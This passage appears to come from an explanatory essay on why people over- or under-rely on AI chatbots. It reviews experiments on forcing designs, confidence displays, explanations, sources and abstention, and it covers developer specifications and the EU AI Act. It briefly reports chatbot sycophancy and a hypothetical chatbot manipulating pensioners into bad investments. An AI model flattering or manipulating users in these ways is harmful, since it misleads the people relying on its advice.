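The best-known experiment on reducing over-reliance predates ChatGPT. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient.

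Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used designs meant to make people think first, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions. These participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The researchers found no clear difference between these designs, so the results below combine them.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate suggestion and 27% with the forcing designs. People without AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same questions, so the designs undid only part of the harm. On the whole task, which also required finding the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that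 could be due to chance.

The forcing designs made almost no difference to overall accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without them. Since the designs helped people when the AI was wrong, they must have made people slightly less accurate when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy difficult thinking. In this group, the rate of following a wrong ingredient suggestion fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. But the share who picked the right ingredient rose about equally in both groups, so the evidence that forcing designs widen the gap between the groups is weak.

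The people who enjoy thinking also liked the forcing designs less than the immediate suggestions. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they gave the forcing designs 3.44 out of five and the immediate suggestions 3.75. The others had no clear preference. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such obstacles more readily than consumers, who usually abandon products that demand effort.

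How much time an answer-first rule adds depends on what people have to answer. If Ruth had to write each letter herself before seeing the chatbot's draft, she would save no time. If she only had to note the client's appeal deadline first, it might take her a minute, and she would notice if the draft gave a different date.

A more recent trial tested questions about longer pieces of AI work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some with planted errors. Before judging a draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

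Ghosh and colleagues report that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most. People who got it over-relied clearly less than people who got the what-if question, but not clearly less than people who got no question. The what-if group over-relied the most, although users found that question more helpful. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures but the least accurate in an adjusted analysis in the paper. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were harder, so right and wrong answers may be swapped in it.

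### When more caution makes things worse

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured over-reliance and under-reliance in the same experiment. They asked 397 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. After answering, participants saw advice from GPT-4o, half of it wrong, and could change their answer. One group saw the advice alone. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's less certain words shaded red, or an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

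The table applies the experiment's results to a more accurate chatbot. Suppose it gives Ruth 100 answers that all differ from her own, and it is right on 90 and she is right on the other ten. The percentages are the experiment's acceptance rates for advice that differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Ruth's right answers in the end |
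|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59 (66%) | 6 (56%) | 63.8 |
| With a reminder to verify | 64 (71%) | 4 (44%) | 69.5 |
| With uncertain words shaded | 47 (52%) | 4 (38%) | 53.0 |
| With the answer only implied | 52 (58%) | 4 (37%) | 58.5 |

Shading stops Ruth from accepting about two wrong answers but makes her reject about 13 right ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, shading helps only when the chatbot is wrong more than 44% of the time. But suppose rejecting a correct sentence means ten minutes of rewriting, while accepting a wrong deadline loses the company 300 minutes. Shading then wastes about 126 minutes and saves 540. It is worth using if following wrong advice does more than seven times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

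The reminder looks best because it reduced both kinds of mistake, but this result is uncertain. The changes in how often people accepted right advice could all be due to chance, and none of the remedies clearly improved people's use of advice on a second task, estimating numbers. In Skitka's flight simulation, displaying the word "Verify" made no difference. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a reminder that appears on every answer. People who know that a chatbot is right 90% of the time might also respond differently from people whose chatbot was wrong half the time.

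In the logic task, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. People who use their confidence to decide how much to check may therefore check too little when they have chosen wrongly.

### Telling people how sure the chatbot is

If a chatbot showed doubt only when it was wrong, people would reject its correct answers less often. Current uncertainty scores are much less reliable than that. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing these scores to 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions using GPT-4o-mini. The model was wrong on half of the questions. All participants could follow links and search the web.

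| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Uncertain words shaded red | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the three reduced over-reliance, and none clearly changed accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the chatbot more often overall, whereas in Bo and colleagues' logic task it seemed to make them more suspicious. Perhaps the unshaded words in the medical answers looked safe. Agreeing more often would help if the chatbot were usually right. If it gave 90 right answers and ten wrong ones, the rates in the table imply that people would make about 84 correct decisions with shading and 79 without.

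People who saw scores for each step were also less likely to open the links or search the web. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If the scores are wrong, relying on them is a poor substitute for checking, and the researchers note that models often remain overconfident when they make mistakes.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some participants took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

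The same researchers showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. People rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 out of five for accuracy, and those marked low-confidence 3.62. Right answers scored only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the experiment doesn't show how much an accurate label would help. It also measured people's impressions, not their decisions.

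Once people learned whether the answer was right, the confidence label had little further effect on their opinion of the chatbot. But people lost more trust in it after a wrong answer marked high-confidence than after a right answer marked low-confidence. A developer that wants to keep its users' trust therefore has some reason to make its chatbot sound less sure, even if users then reject more good advice.

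### Explanations and sources

An explanation can expose a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answer came with sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. Explanations don't reliably prevent under-reliance either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people kept rejecting correct predictions even though the model had explained them.

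*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which is part of Sun's thesis on varied explanations, reports a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged claims with the help of an AI and could easily open the evidence behind its verdict. The researchers varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether it was right. People used the evidence in all the versions, but less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed, so they may not check an explanation that is wrong but well written.

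Sources help if people read them. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite an experiment in which checking the sources made people better at telling when they could rely on the AI, although some over-reliance remained. But people often don't click on links, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they do little to support the answer. Some of the people interviewed about confidence labels suggested quoting the relevant passage next to the answer. Ruth could then compare the draft's deadline with the wording of the policy without opening a 40-page document.

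### A chatbot that declines to answer

A chatbot could also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. In the example of Ruth's 100 answers, withholding a wrong answer removes a 56% chance that she follows it, but withholding a right one removes a 66% chance that she accepts it. She therefore gains only if more than about 54% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. That is hard for a chatbot that makes ten mistakes in 100 answers, because it has to find them among 90 right ones.

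Declining to answer can also change how people treat the rest of the chatbot's advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight financial decisions by each of 455 people, on subjects such as credit cards and retirement. The AI advised one group on every decision. It withheld advice from the other group on two of the first six decisions, which the researchers chose at random, although that group had been told the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help.

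On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted it 38% of the time if the AI had always given advice and 53% if it had sometimes declined. Everyone else accepted it 73% of the time if the AI had always given advice and 68% if it had sometimes declined, a difference that could be chance. The confident people made up only a quarter of the participants, so the two effects cancel out on average.

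The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. The experiment therefore shows that declining to answer can reduce under-reliance among confident people, but not whether it would also lead them to accept more wrong advice. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual performance on the decisions did not predict it.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people, who have to compare each suggestion with their own view. The change in acceptance over time fits this explanation. When their first answer was wrong, confident people who received constant advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance did not fall among those whose AI sometimes declined to give any. Confident people also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that this explains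 only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose.

### Stepping in only when it matters

Most of these remedies apply to every answer, so they burden users even when nothing is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For instance, a chatbot could ask Ruth to state the deadline herself when a draft mentions one, but add no extra step when she wants a friendlier opening.

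Liu and colleagues linked over-reliance to skipped instructions and wholesale pasting. They propose that software could watch for this behaviour and interrupt only the users who seem to be relying too much, but they have not yet tested whether interrupting them helps. The software would also have to record what people click, type and copy, which many would object to, especially if their employer could see it.

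### At work and in school

Employers and schools can change the conditions under which people use a chatbot. The puzzle experiment with pay and feedback suggests that people reject more wrong answers when they have a reason to care and soon learn of their mistakes. An insurer could provide similar feedback by sending each complaint about a letter to the person who signed it.

Training seems to help people reject wrong advice more than it helps them notice what is missing. When Skitka explained the two kinds of automation error to students, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many problems that the monitor had not flagged. Ruth might learn from this training to question a deadline in a draft, but still not notice that the paragraph about appeals is missing. A checklist of what every letter must contain might work better for omissions, since it doesn't rely on the chatbot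 to mention them.

Another remedy is for people to write the first draft themselves and use the chatbot as a critic. This helped the non-experts in the advertising experiment, and it keeps people practicing their writing, but it gives up most of the time saved. A compromise is to do it occasionally. If Ruth wrote one letter in 20 herself, she would give up 5% of the time the chatbot saves her. Nobody knows whether that would be enough practice to maintain her skill.

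Ghosh and colleagues describe a tool that kept programming students from passively copying code by making them explain their reasoning step by step before it gave them any. Like the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial, it leaves some of the work to the student.

Testing people without AI shows what they can do alone, which an essay or letter written with a chatbot can't. It should also give them a reason to practise. But the Turkish students with the plain chatbot still learned less despite facing graded exams without AI, perhaps because they didn't notice it happening. A short test early in the course might therefore do more good than a final exam, if students get the result before they settle into a habit. The drawback of testing without AI is that it can penalise people for lacking a skill they will never need alone. A school has good reason to test whether students can construct an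 argument without AI, but less reason to test whether they can format a bibliography.

### What developers promise

Developers can try to build restraint into the chatbot itself. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest, but accepts reliance they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This standard is close to Frankfurt's view of autonomy and has the same difficulty, because a chatbot can seldom determine what a person would endorse.

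OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models not to be sycophantic or pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting people's real-world ties. It discourages behaviour that could add to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may behave differently. Anthropic's figures on sycophancy in conversations about relationships suggest that this gap can be large and that training can narrow it. Making answers less oracle-like also has a drawback, since Cheng and colleagues found that the models that changed most received lower quality scores.

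### What European law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act directly address these problems. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025 and cover chatbots. A chatbot secretly instructed to talk lonely pensioners into bad investments would probably violate them, but ordinary sycophancy probably would not, because nobody intends it to manipulate.

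Article 14 addresses automation bias by name, but only for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Providers must design these systems so the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. A general chatbot that drafts Ruth's letters would normally fall outside this article.

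The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed that year, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies could use the delay to test whether their staff catch the system's mistakes, because people follow a system even when they know it can fail, as Skitka's students did.
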